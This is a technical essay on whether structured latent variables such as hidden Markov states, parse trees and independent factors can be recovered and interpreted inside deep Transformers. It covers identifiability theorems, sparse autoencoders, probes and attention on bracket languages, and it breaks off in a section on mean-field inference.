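# Structured Latent Variables in Deep Transformers: Whether They Remain Interpretable Across Positions and Layers

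## What a structured latent variable is, and what a Transformer's positions and layers do to it

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes but that a model assumes in order to explain the data. The topic of a news article is latent because the reader sees only the words, but it explains why "striker" and "penalty" appear together in an article about football. Structured latent variables are several such quantities linked by stated rules, such as a row of hidden states in which each state depends on the one before. They have a long history in language processing, and Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, credit latent-variable models with basic advances in translation, topic modelling, part-of-speech tagging and learning grammars from raw text.

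A Transformer is the neural-network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a long list of numbers, then revises every list at each layer, mixing in information from other tokens. The standard design includes no topics, states or parse trees. Researchers want to know whether a Transformer can still contain something as easy to read as a sequence of hidden states, either because they built it in or because training produced it.

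### A chain, a tree and a set of factors

The simplest structure is a chain. A hidden Markov model gives every word in a sentence one hidden state out of a fixed list. Each state depends only on the previous state, and each word depends only on its own state, so the joint probability of the words $x$ and the states $z$ is a product:

$$p(x,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,p(x_t \mid z_t)$$

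Suppose the states are Noun and Verb, the sentence is "dogs bark", and the first state is known to be Noun. A Noun produces "dogs" with probability 0.1 and "bark" (as on a tree) with probability 0.05, while a Verb produces "bark" with probability 0.2. After a Noun, the next state is Verb with probability 0.6 and Noun with probability 0.4. Then Noun–Verb has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012, and Noun–Noun has probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.002. Dividing 0.012 by the total of 0.014 gives a probability of about 0.86 that "bark" is a verb here. Working out the states from the words in this way is called inference. The number of possible state sequences grows exponentially with sentence length, but when the states form a chain, a dynamic program can sum over the sequences without listing them.

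A chain represents some facts about language poorly. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", a test sentence from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), the verb "do" agrees with "pictures", even though "Martha" is right next to it. A grammar explains this with a tree in which one node covers "the pictures of Martha" and is a plural noun phrase. Each node is a latent variable whose value is a phrase type, and the grammar's rules give the probability that a phrase of one type splits into parts of certain other types.

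The last structure is a set of independent factors. In factor analysis, the observed vector is a weighted sum of a few hidden numbers plus noise: $y = Fz + \mu + \varepsilon$. For text, one factor might represent formality and another sentiment, each free to vary while the other stays fixed. Independent factors count as structured here because independence is also a stated relation between parts, and a demanding one, though Kim and colleagues reserve the word "structured" for variables whose parts depend on one another, which would exclude plain factors. A factorial hidden Markov model combines the two kinds of relation. Its parts are dependent within each chain, but the chains are independent of one another and jointly produce each word, which makes exact inference infeasible even with dynamic programming.

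People call these models interpretable because each variable has a name, a known range of values and stated relations to the others. The name is the weakest of the three, because a person has to supply it unless the model's design fixes the variable's role. For example, a hidden Markov model fitted to unlabelled text returns states numbered 1 to K, and someone has to look at the words assigned to state 7 and decide that it means "verb".

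Shen (2022), in *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, gives an example of latent variables whose role is fixed by design. The task was to write restaurant descriptions from short data records. The variables cut each description into segments and tied each segment to one record, so that "at moderate prices" belonged only to the price record. Shen calls such variables "human interpretable by definition". They were also useful, since rules against repeating or skipping a record cut omitted facts from 15 to 3 across 120 test descriptions. But their interpretability depended on each segment drawing on a single record, which a Transformer does not guarantee.

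### Inside a Transformer

A Transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

A layer has two parts. Attention computes, for each position, a set of weights over the positions it can draw on; the weights are positive and sum to one, and they depend on how well a "query" vector from the receiving position matches a "key" vector from each source. Attention then adds up "value" vectors from the sources in those proportions. The feedforward block comes next. It applies one nonlinear function to each position separately, with no traffic between positions. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues do in *Understanding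 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h$ holds the vectors at all positions and MLP is the feedforward block. GPT-3, the 2020 language model, stacks 96 of these layers.

Attention makes one position's vector reflect many tokens, which researchers call context mixing. In a toy example, the text is "river bank" and the starting vectors are (1, 0) for "river" and (0, 1) for "bank", so the first number measures river content and the second measures bank content. Each layer consists only of attention, which replaces each vector with a weighted average that puts weight 0.7 on the position itself and 0.3 on its neighbour. After one layer, the vectors are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After two, the first is 0.7 × (0.7, 0.3) + 0.3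 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.58, 0.42), and the second is (0.42, 0.58). Both vectors now contain content from both words, and the difference between them in each number has shrunk from 1 to 0.16.

Most current language models let a position draw only on itself and on earlier positions. "River" then stays pure at (1, 0), but "bank" loses more of its own content than before. It goes to (0.3, 0.7) after one layer and (0.51, 0.49) after two, so its position ends up holding slightly more river than bank.

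The toy exaggerates the mixing because it replaces the old vector with the attention output, while a real layer adds the two. With that addition, in the version where both positions see each other, the river share at "bank" is 15% after one layer and about 25% after two, compared with 30% and 42% without it. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured real networks and found that the residual connection and normalisation cancel much of attention's mixing within a layer.

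Mixing does not have to destroy information. Anyone who knows the weights 0.7 and 0.3 can undo the averaging with algebra, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that a token's identity was often recoverable even where other tokens contributed more to its vector. A real network also transforms the vectors it moves, and can place a neighbour's information in a different part of the space, where it does not interfere with the token's own. But the averaging weights change with every sentence and the feedforward blocks are nonlinear, so no single formula can undo the mixing for every sentence.

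The toy example is also unrealistically simple because its first coordinate means "river" by construction. In the residual stream, no coordinate has a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. To find a latent variable there, one therefore has to find its direction as well as its value.

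### Two difficulties for anyone looking for latent variables

In a hidden Markov model, the fifth state corresponds to the fifth word, but in a Transformer, the vector at position five also contains information from positions one to four, and sometimes from later ones. If a researcher can decode from the vector at the verb that the subject is plural, the network may have computed this at the noun and copied it to the verb. It is then unclear whether there is one variable with several copies or several variables that happen to agree.

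Depth causes the other difficulty, because different layers process different information. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) summarises the usual picture, in which early layers encode local and surface information and deeper layers encode more abstract and hierarchical information. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) that early layers favour frequent tokens as provisional guesses, which later layers refine to suit the context. A variable that is easy to read at layer 10 may therefore be absent at layer 3 and take another form at layer 60.

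A hidden Markov model represents a text of 1,000 tokens with 1,000 hidden states. A 96-layer Transformer produces 96,000 vectors for the same text, each with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Nothing in the architecture marks which vectors are versions of the same variable, so even keeping track of them is hard. Kerce and Fox, in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), blame the single residual stream, which they say entangles all computation and hides which component does what. They propose splitting the stream in two.

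### Whose latent variables?

The phrase "latent variable" covers objects of different standing, and confusion between them causes a good deal of cross-talk.

Some latent variables are part of the process that produced the text, whether or not any network represents them. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) lists syntactic roles, a speaker's intent and the topic of a discourse as examples. An experimenter who generates text with a hidden Markov model knows the true states and can compare a network's activations with them. Ordinary web text doesn't come with a record of its true states. The closest substitute is linguists' annotations, which are themselves based on a theory.

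Built-in latent variables are part of the network's design and training objective. According to *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023), they differ from an arbitrary hidden layer because the designer means them to capture a specific aspect of the data. *StructVAE* (2018), for example, is a variational autoencoder, a generative model trained to encode data into latent variables with a set prior distribution and to reconstruct the data from them. Its latent variable is a tree that represents the meaning of a sentence, and the decoder has to produce the sentence from that tree. A latent variable may not capture what the designer intended, since a strong enough decoder can learn to produce its output without using the variable.

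Researchers estimate fitted latent variables from the activations of a trained network. *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations* (2022) did this with BERT, a Transformer that uses context in both directions, and recovered a network of hidden states from its vectors. The states did not necessarily match established linguistic annotations. This mismatch alone does not show whether BERT organises language in its own way or the fitting method imposed its own organisation.

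### Four tests

To count as interpretable, a latent variable in a deep Transformer must be readable by a person. It should also be unique, come out the same when the fit is repeated, and be used by the network. A variable can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

Researchers usually read a known variable with a linear probe, a linear map trained on labelled examples to predict the variable, say singular or plural, from the activation vector. If the probe predicts well on new text, the activations carry the information in an accessible form. Barez and colleagues advise also training the probe on random labels as a control, because doing well on those reflects the probe's capacity to memorise.

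Unlike a probe, which can find only what someone thought to label, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which typically has several times more entries than the vector has coordinates. Training balances reconstruction error against a penalty on how strongly the entries are active. Each entry is called a feature, and a person or another model then has to name it from the passages where it is active, so two people may well interpret the same feature differently.

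Statisticians call latent variables identifiable when the data determine them uniquely, up to a harmless change such as reordering. Even in factor analysis, the factors are not identifiable if they follow a normal distribution, because one can rotate them, rotate the weights to compensate, and predict exactly the same data. If the factors were "formality" and "sentiment", two blends of them would therefore fit the data equally well.

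Stability is different from uniqueness. A fitting procedure is stable if it gives the same answer when rerun with another random seed or another sample of text. An answer is unique if unlimited data would rule out all the others. A procedure with a strong built-in preference can return the same answer every time even though others fit equally well, and an optimiser can repeatedly miss a unique answer. Barez and colleagues report that different seeds can produce substantially different dictionaries in sparse autoencoders. This finding alone does not establish whether several dictionaries fit equally well or the optimiser is missing a unique one.

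Testing whether the network uses a variable requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation in the middle of a run and measures the effect on the output. One intervention deletes a direction $w$ by replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}w$. Another, activation patching, inserts a value recorded on a different input. For the sentence about Martha, one could take the "number" component from a run on "The picture of Martha" and insert it into the run on "The pictures of Martha". If the network then assigns a higher probability to "does" than to "do", and its other predictions stay about the same, that is good evidence that it uses the variable. A probe can't show this, because activations may contain information that no later layer uses. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may keep a second copy of the same information at another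 position or in a later layer, where the intervention would miss it.

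## Theorems on when latent variables can be recovered

We can partly determine mathematically whether latent variables are unique, without inspecting a particular network. We assume a process that generates the data and work out whether a different set of latent variables would have produced exactly the same data.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained copy of it has the same internal representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the latent variables that generated the data. Structural identifiability is harder to establish, because all the copies could agree and still not match those variables.

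### Rotations that leave no trace

In factor analysis with normally distributed factors, two blends of formality and sentiment fit the data as well as the originals do. To see why, suppose that formality $z_1$ and sentiment $z_2$ are independent across texts, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Their joint density depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, so its contour lines are circles. Now define two other variables by turning the axes 45 degrees:

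$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Since $u_1^2+u_2^2=z_1^2+z_2^2$, the new variables are also independent and standard normal. A measurement that was $3z_1+z_2$ becomes $2.83u_1-1.41u_2$, and its value on each text is unchanged.

Independent variables have circular joint contours only if they are normal. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the data would fill a square, and turning the axes by 45 degrees would stand the square on its corner. Then $u_1$ could reach its maximum only when $u_2$ was zero, so they would not be independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to find the directions along which a linear mixture separates into independent parts. It succeeds, up to order and scale, as long as at most one part is normal.

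When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is not enough to recover the latent variables, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999. For example, given two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point (0.5, 0.84) becomes (0, 1) on the normal scale, (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.76) after converting back. The new variables are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the originals.

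*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), by Locatello and colleagues, contains the best-known theorem on recovery. It shows that, for arbitrary data generated from independent factors, a method that separates one set of factors must mix up a rival set, and unlabelled observations cannot reveal which set is real. The theorem doesn't directly apply to chains and trees, because their variables are dependent, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) mentions that a similar result probably holds for dependent factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data, unlike the arbitrary data in the theorem, may have structure that leads a model to the true factors. The remaining questions are which extra assumptions make recovery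 possible and whether language satisfies them.

### What next-token prediction pins down

A language model has something that the methods in Locatello's theorem lack. Every context comes with the token that followed it, which works much like a label. The model turns its last vector $h(x)$ for a context $x$ into probabilities by comparing it with an output vector $w_y$ for each token $y$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(h(x)\cdot w_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(h(x)\cdot w_{y'})}.$$

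Dividing by the probability of a reference token $y_0$ cancels the denominator, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=h(x)\cdot(w_y-w_{y_0}).$$

Suppose two models with $d$-dimensional vectors assign the same probability to every token in every context. For any $d$ tokens other than $y_0$, let the differences $w_y-w_{y_0}$ be the columns of a matrix $M$ for one model and $M'$ for the other. Then $M^\top h(x)=M'^\top h'(x)$. If $M$ is invertible, $h(x)=(M^\top)^{-1}M'^\top h'(x)$, so the same matrix converts $h'(x)$ to $h(x)$ in every context. Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2021. The requirement that $M$ be invertible, called diversity, is easy to meet because random starting weights followed by training almost never produce exactly dependent columns.

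This shows that the two models agree, but not that either contains anything a person would recognise. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to supply that link. In their generative model, a list of discrete concepts $c$, such as topic and language, produces both the context and the next token:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c).$$

The concepts may depend on one another in any pattern. Under further conditions, the model's last vector is approximately

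$$h(x)\approx A\,[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)]_i+b.$$

The square brackets contain the log probability of each complete setting of the concepts, given the context. $A$ and $b$ are the same for all contexts. If two contexts differ only in one binary concept, the difference between their vectors lies along a fixed direction. That would explain why the step from "woman" to "man" resembles the step from "queen" to "king", and why linear probes often work.

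The further conditions are more demanding than diversity. The context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. The $d+1$ tokens used in the diversity condition must also be nearly interchangeable as evidence, so that swapping one for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not the context is known. A vector with 4,096 coordinates requires 4,097 such tokens. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because one concept can produce many tokens. But a token like "striker" makes football a much more likely topic, and it is hard to see where thousands of tokens that differ so little as evidence would come from.

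The generative model also assumes that the context and the next token are related only through the concepts. For example, "Francisco" is likely to follow "San", so the list of concepts must include something like "partway through the name San Francisco" to reproduce this pattern. One can always add such entries, but they make the list look less like the human-interpretable concepts of the title.

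Even if all the conditions hold, $A$ may discard a lot of information. Twenty binary concepts have 1,048,576 joint settings, and a vector with 4,096 coordinates cannot preserve that many independent log probabilities. Some concepts may still be readable from the vector, but recovering the full distribution requires further assumptions.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on the Llama 2 and Pythia model families, using counterfactual pairs for 27 binary concepts. A linear classifier for each concept pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between the paired vectors, and mostly away from the directions of other concepts. Some agreement was to be expected, since the differences and the classifiers' training data came from the same pairs. Their simulations are more informative about the theorem because the true concepts are known. Linear classification became more accurate as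 the number of observed variables increased and as they determined the concepts more fully.

All of this assumes perfect prediction, which no language model achieves. Nearly perfect prediction does not guarantee nearly matching vectors. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an example of two models whose representations are highly dissimilar even though their predictions differ by only a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gap that training reduces. The divergence can be small despite a large internal difference when tokens are rare. If one model gives a token probability one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their log probabilities differ by 6.9, but the divergence may be only about 0.000006. The same paper defines a stricter distance between models under which similar predictions do imply similar vectors, but a low training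 loss does not guarantee that this distance is small.

### A linear map is not a list of variables

Let $a$ be the log-odds that the subject is plural and $b$ the log-odds that the sentence is in the past tense. One model stores the vector $(a,b)$, and another stores $(a+b,b)$. If a token's output vector is $(w_1,w_2)$ in the first model, it can be $(w_1,w_2-w_1)$ in the second, because

$$w_1a+w_2b=w_1(a+b)+(w_2-w_1)b.$$

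The two models make identical predictions, but the second model's first coordinate rises both when the subject is more clearly plural and when the sentence is more clearly in the past tense, so neither "plural" nor "past tense" alone describes it. The angle between the two concepts is also arbitrary, at 90 degrees in the first model and 45 in the second. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) states the general result that next-token training determines a model's vectors at best up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch and shear as well as rotate. A small angle between two concept directions is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are related, unless something other than the loss fixes the angles.

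This is a problem for researchers who want to find the network's variables without deciding in advance what they are. Researchers with labels can avoid it, because a probe trained on sentences labeled singular or plural will find the plural direction in either model.

ICA offers one remedy. Whitening first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, which reduces the unknown linear map to a rotation. ICA then determines the rotation up to the order and signs of the components. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues prove that small mismatches between training runs stay small through both steps, which makes the result repeatable. Recovering the true concepts requires further assumptions about the data, including that the concepts are independent, which is a poor description of language because topic, register and vocabulary are correlated.

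The guarantee is weaker still for earlier layers. The linear theorem covers only the last vector before the output probabilities, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) studies only that vector and the output vectors because existing theory is limited to them. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers for models whose outputs are already identifiable. If the later layers never stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of $1+\lambda$, the earlier representations of two perfectly trained copies match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error bound proportional to $\sqrt{2\lambda+\lambda^2}$. The bound loosens quickly as $\lambda$ grows, with the square root rising from 0.46 at $\lambda=0.1$ to 1.73 at $\lambda=1$.

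A language model probably violates this condition in many directions. If an early layer holds information that later layers discard, such as the exact wording of a distant sentence, those later layers shrink the corresponding distances towards zero and no useful $\lambda$ exists. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, though some common regularisation methods push networks towards it. Later attention also draws on the vectors at all positions, so the representation in the theorem has to include all of them. The general statement of the theorem doesn't prevent the leftover rotation from mixing positions.

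### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

Sparsity, meaning that only a few of many possible variables are active at once, can remove the remaining ambiguity. Suppose three variables share a two-dimensional vector, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the observed vector is (2, 2). If only one variable can be active, it must be the third, with value 2. If two can be active, the first and second together, both with value 2, explain the vector equally well.

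The general rule comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most $k$ variables are active, any two settings of the variables differ in at most $2k$ entries. Two different settings therefore cannot produce the same vector if every set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly independent. In the example, any two directions are independent but all three are not, so recovery works for $k=1$ and can fail for $k=2$.

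Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, connect this rule to networks trained to predict labels. They assume that the log probabilities of the labels are linear in the true latent variables, apart from a shared offset. Let $n'$ be the number of independent directions in which the latent variables affect the labels, and $m$ the number of coordinates in the network's vector. If $m\geq n'$, the part of the vector that affects an optimal network's predictions is a linear function of the latent variables. If $m<n'$, the optimal vector is in general a nonlinear function of them. In a simulation with $n'=8$, a nonlinear encoder outperformed a linear one at 2, 4 and 6 coordinates, and both predicted almost perfectly with 8 or more.

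For a language model, the labels are tokens. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, while the vector often has only a few thousand coordinates. Nobody knows $n'$ for English. If next-token log probabilities vary in more independent ways than the vector has coordinates, even the linear result fails. The result in *I Predict Therefore I Am* does not apply in that case either, because it assumes that the network can match the true probabilities.

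Zhou and Klindt prove that, given enough coordinates, single variables can be recovered from a linear mixture in two ways. One applies when the vector has exactly as many coordinates as there are latent variables, its entries cannot be negative, and training favours small activations. Non-negative variables fill one corner of the space, and a rotation would push some points out of it, so each coordinate has to hold a single variable. The result needs further assumptions about how labels generate the variables, and the residual stream takes negative values, so the result has little direct bearing on the residual stream.

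The other way uses sparsity and the rule about $2k$ directions, and is more relevant to sparse autoencoders. It shows that a unique sparse solution exists when the mixing matrix is known, but a sparse autoencoder also has to learn that matrix. In the simulations, a sparse decoder trained on the true variables recovered them almost perfectly at every sparsity level tried. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and the correlation was noticeably lower when more were active.

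Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, take up the problem of learning the dictionary. They first prove that a stable dictionary is not enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well and still switch on different features for the same input. They then give sufficient conditions for both the dictionary and the feature strengths to be nearly unique, up to order and sign:

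- The autoencoder reconstructs almost every activation vector well.
- For any two inputs, the directions active on either of them are close to perpendicular as a group.
- Features appear in varied combinations, so that no two always occur together, and their strengths vary as well.

The condition on directions is $(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\leq\lVert Dz\rVert^2\leq(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $z$ is any combination of the features active on either of the two inputs. Classical theory would require this for every possible combination of features, which is infeasible to check for a dictionary of 4,096 features. The condition can be estimated from samples when it is restricted to combinations that occur in the data.

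The requirement for varied combinations is a particular problem for structured variables. If a grammar never activates one of two variables without the other, sparsity cannot separate them, and a single feature for the pair is a shorter description. The theorem also guarantees agreement between retrained copies only as the reconstruction error goes to zero. On synthetic data with 768 coordinates and 4,096 true directions, the most expressive of the modified autoencoders reduced the squared error to 0.001, and retrained copies agreed almost completely on which features were active. On layer 12 of the small language model Pythia-160M, the error was still 0.148 on inputs scaled to length one, and agreement was far lower.

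Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that even an optimal autoencoder can fail to recover the true variables when too many are active. In one example, three true variables have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the second and third point in opposite directions along one shared coordinate. The compressed vector is therefore (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). For this arrangement an optimal autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which shrinks the largest variable to a fifth of its true value and sets the third to zero.

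This failure is only partly due to the autoencoder. Any method that prefers sparse explanations would choose the values (0.5, 0.2, 0) over the true ones, because they are sparser and produce exactly the same compressed vector. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in the limit where nearly every variable is off at any moment, which amounts to one active variable at a time. But a token in ordinary text has a part of speech, a topic, a language and a place in a sentence at once, and autoencoders for language models commonly allow dozens of active features. Their autoencoder is also simplified, with no bias terms and the same weights for encoding and decoding, so the exact solution may not carry over to the autoencoders used in practice.

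Liu and colleagues give some idea of how large the gap is in practice. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the last layer of three Pythia models and looked for the feature that best matched each of the 27 concepts, as measured by a supervised classifier. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds.

### Levels of structure and neighbouring positions

Sparse autoencoders usually treat each vector as a separate sample. This discards evidence required by the available theorem on latent variables arranged in levels over time. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning*, consider a process with $L$ levels. At each time step, only the lowest level produces the observation directly, with some noise. Each level depends on its own past and on the level above it. In a text, the top level might be a topic,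 the next a sentence plan and the lowest word classes.

A single observation reveals little about the topic because it depends on the topic only through the lower levels, which add noise. Li and colleagues prove that $2L+1$ adjacent observations (the current one, $L$ before it and $L$ after it) are enough to identify all $L$ levels at a given moment. For three levels, seven observations are enough. The proof uses the fact that the past, present and future observations are independent given the complete current hidden state. Each group therefore provides separate evidence about that state, and under the theorem's conditions only one set of hidden states, up to relabelling, fits all three groups together. Each side needs $L$ observations because one observation has only as many coordinates as one level, so fewer could not carry enough information about $L$ levels.

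So far the theorem has recovered the levels only jointly, possibly mixed together. A second step separates the levels, using the absence of direct links between each level and the level above it at the previous time step. A third step separates the variables within each level. The second and third steps both require the hidden variables to respond in sufficiently varied ways to their past and to the levels above.

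When a method reads a Transformer one position at a time, each vector it reads already contains information from earlier tokens but, in a model that looks only backwards, none from later ones. The vector at position 50 can at best hold a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the first 50 tokens. If token 52 reveals that a new topic began at token 50, only the vectors from position 52 onwards can contain that information. A method that shuffles the vectors and fits each one separately also loses the link between neighbours. The theorem neither guarantees that such a method will succeed nor proves that it must fail.

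Language fits these assumptions badly. They require observations and hidden variables that vary continuously, with the same number of coordinates at each level, but tokens are discrete and a topic can last for a thousand of them. Li and colleagues tested their method on synthetic series and on data such as weather records and human motion, but not on text. On the synthetic series, its estimates correlated with the true variables at between 0.77 and 0.94.

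### One task, many attention patterns

The theorems so far concern the vectors in a network. Researchers also try to infer latent variables from the components that compute those vectors, for example from the attention patterns of a head. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* using Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The natural latent variable is a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and the next closing bracket must match the last item on it. An easily interpretable network would attend to that last open bracket.

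Wen and colleagues prove that attention need not do so. They take a two-layer Transformer whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket, and derive what they call the balance condition. Let $s(q,o)$ be the attention score that a closing bracket $q$ gives to an opening bracket $o$, and $s(q,c)$ the score it gives to the partner $c$ that closes $o$. The condition is that

$$s(q,o)-s(q,c)=a_o \quad\text{for every closing bracket } q,$$

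where $a_o$ may depend on the pair but not on $q$. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If the opening bracket contributes a value vector $v$ and its partner contributes $-e^{a_o}v$, the pair therefore cancels out exactly. Only the brackets that are still open remain in the total.

The condition is also necessary for the network to predict optimally at every length, apart from a technical requirement on the value vectors. Inserting thousands of matched pairs into a text does not change which bracket has to close next. But if each pair left a small residue, the residues would add up and, after normalisation, outweigh the information about the open brackets.

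Completely uniform attention satisfies the condition. In the text "[()", the square bracket contributes a vector $p$, the round opening bracket contributes $r$, and the round closing bracket contributes $-r$. With equal weights, the total is proportional to $p$, and the feedforward block can compute from it that "]" is the only legal closing bracket. The attention pattern is the same for every text, so someone who looked only at attention maps would miss the latent variable, the stack, even though the vector that attention produces encodes it.

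Wen and colleagues show a similar result for weights. Deleting weights from a sufficiently large random Transformer can approximate almost any given Transformer. Any single weight matrix can be the same in two pruned networks that approximate quite different Transformers, so inspecting that matrix alone would not reveal which of the two a network computes.

These results show which solutions are possible, but not which ones training finds. In the experiments, training did not favour the readable solution. Two-layer networks with one attention head all predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend to the last open bracket. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. Fixing the first layer to output only bracket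 type and depth, in one particular encoding, reduced the difference to 0.24. Restricting the architecture can therefore make the solution much more consistent across runs, though even then most patterns did not resemble a stack.

The result extends to deeper networks because an added layer can leave its input unchanged if its value matrix is zero and the residual connection carries the vectors through. Every two-layer solution is therefore also a solution for a 96-layer network, which has other solutions that use the extra depth. This establishes that unreadable solutions exist in large models, but does not establish how often training on natural language produces them. Attention heads with recognisable grammatical patterns do occur in language models.

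A recognisable attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer to copy strings of brackets and found a head that attended to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The network could do the task through its residual connections, and its accuracy was above 96%. Their theorems do not rule out interpreting a network as a whole, by tracing how its parts work together and testing the resulting explanation with interventions.

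## Theory that treats the layers as steps of inference

Changes in a latent variable's form between layers would matter less if the layers were successive steps of one inference algorithm. Layer 3 might then hold a rough estimate of a word's hidden state and layer 10 a better one, and anyone who knew the algorithm could interpret both. Several theorists have derived inference algorithms whose steps resemble Transformer layers. These derivations show what the layers can compute, but not that trained networks compute it.

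### Belief propagation and mean-field inference

Most of this work uses one of two algorithms. Both start from a graph whose links connect hidden variables that directly influence each other, and repeatedly pass information along those links.

In belief propagation, each variable sends each neighbour a message that summarises all its evidence except what came from that neighbour. If $\phi_i$ is the variable's own evidence and $\psi$ measures how well two linked values fit together, the message from $i$ to $j$ is

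$$m_{i\to j}(z_j)=\sum_{z_i}\phi_i(z_i)\,\psi(z_i,z_j)\prod_{k\neq j}m_{k\to i}(z_i),$$

where $k$ runs over the other neighbours of $i$. To get a variable's belief, one multiplies its own evidence by all its incoming messages and rescales the result to sum to one. Messages cross one link per round. If the graph is a tree, the beliefs are exact after as many rounds as there are links on its longest path, a number called the diameter. If the graph has loops, evidence can travel round a loop and count twice, so the beliefs are usually only approximate and may never settle.

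Mean-field inference is a cruder method that gives each variable its own probability distribution and repeatedly adjusts it to suit the neighbours' current distributions. A variable's own evidence can return to it through its neighbours and be counted again. Suppose word 1 is a noun with probability 60% on its own evidence, word 2 has no evidence of its own, and matching labels add 4 to the log score. Belief propagation correctly keeps word 1 at 60%, but mean-field inference raises it to 87%, then 98%, and settles at about 99%. A network that ran mean-field inference would therefore produce overconfident probabilities, and comparing them with the exact ones could wrongly suggest that the network did no inference.

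### Word labels and dependency arcs

Wu and Tu (2023), in *Probabilistic Transformer*, started from grammar and arrived at a model close to a Transformer. It gives each word two hidden variables, a label from a fixed list of several hundred and the position of the word's head (the word it depends on grammatically). In "old dogs bark", the head of "old" is "dogs". The model does not require the heads to form a proper tree, which simplifies inference.

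A table $S$ scores how well each label suits each word, and a table $T$ scores how well the labels of a word and its head go together. Let $q_i(a)$ be the current probability that word $i$ has label $a$, and $r_i(j)$ the probability that its head is word $j$. Each mean-field iteration updates the heads and then the labels:

$$r_i(j)\propto\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{a,b}q_i(a)\,q_j(b)\,T_{ab}\Big)$$

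$$q_i(a)\propto\exp\Big(S_{w_i,a}+\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_b\big[r_i(j)\,T_{ab}+r_j(i)\,T_{ba}\big]\,q_j(b)\Big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the word at position $i$ and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. Suppose the first sum is 2 for "old" with "dogs" and 0 for "old" with "bark". With $\lambda=1$, the head of "old" is "dogs" with probability 0.88 and "bark" with probability 0.12. The first term in the brackets then updates the label of "old" using "dogs" and "bark", weighted by these probabilities.

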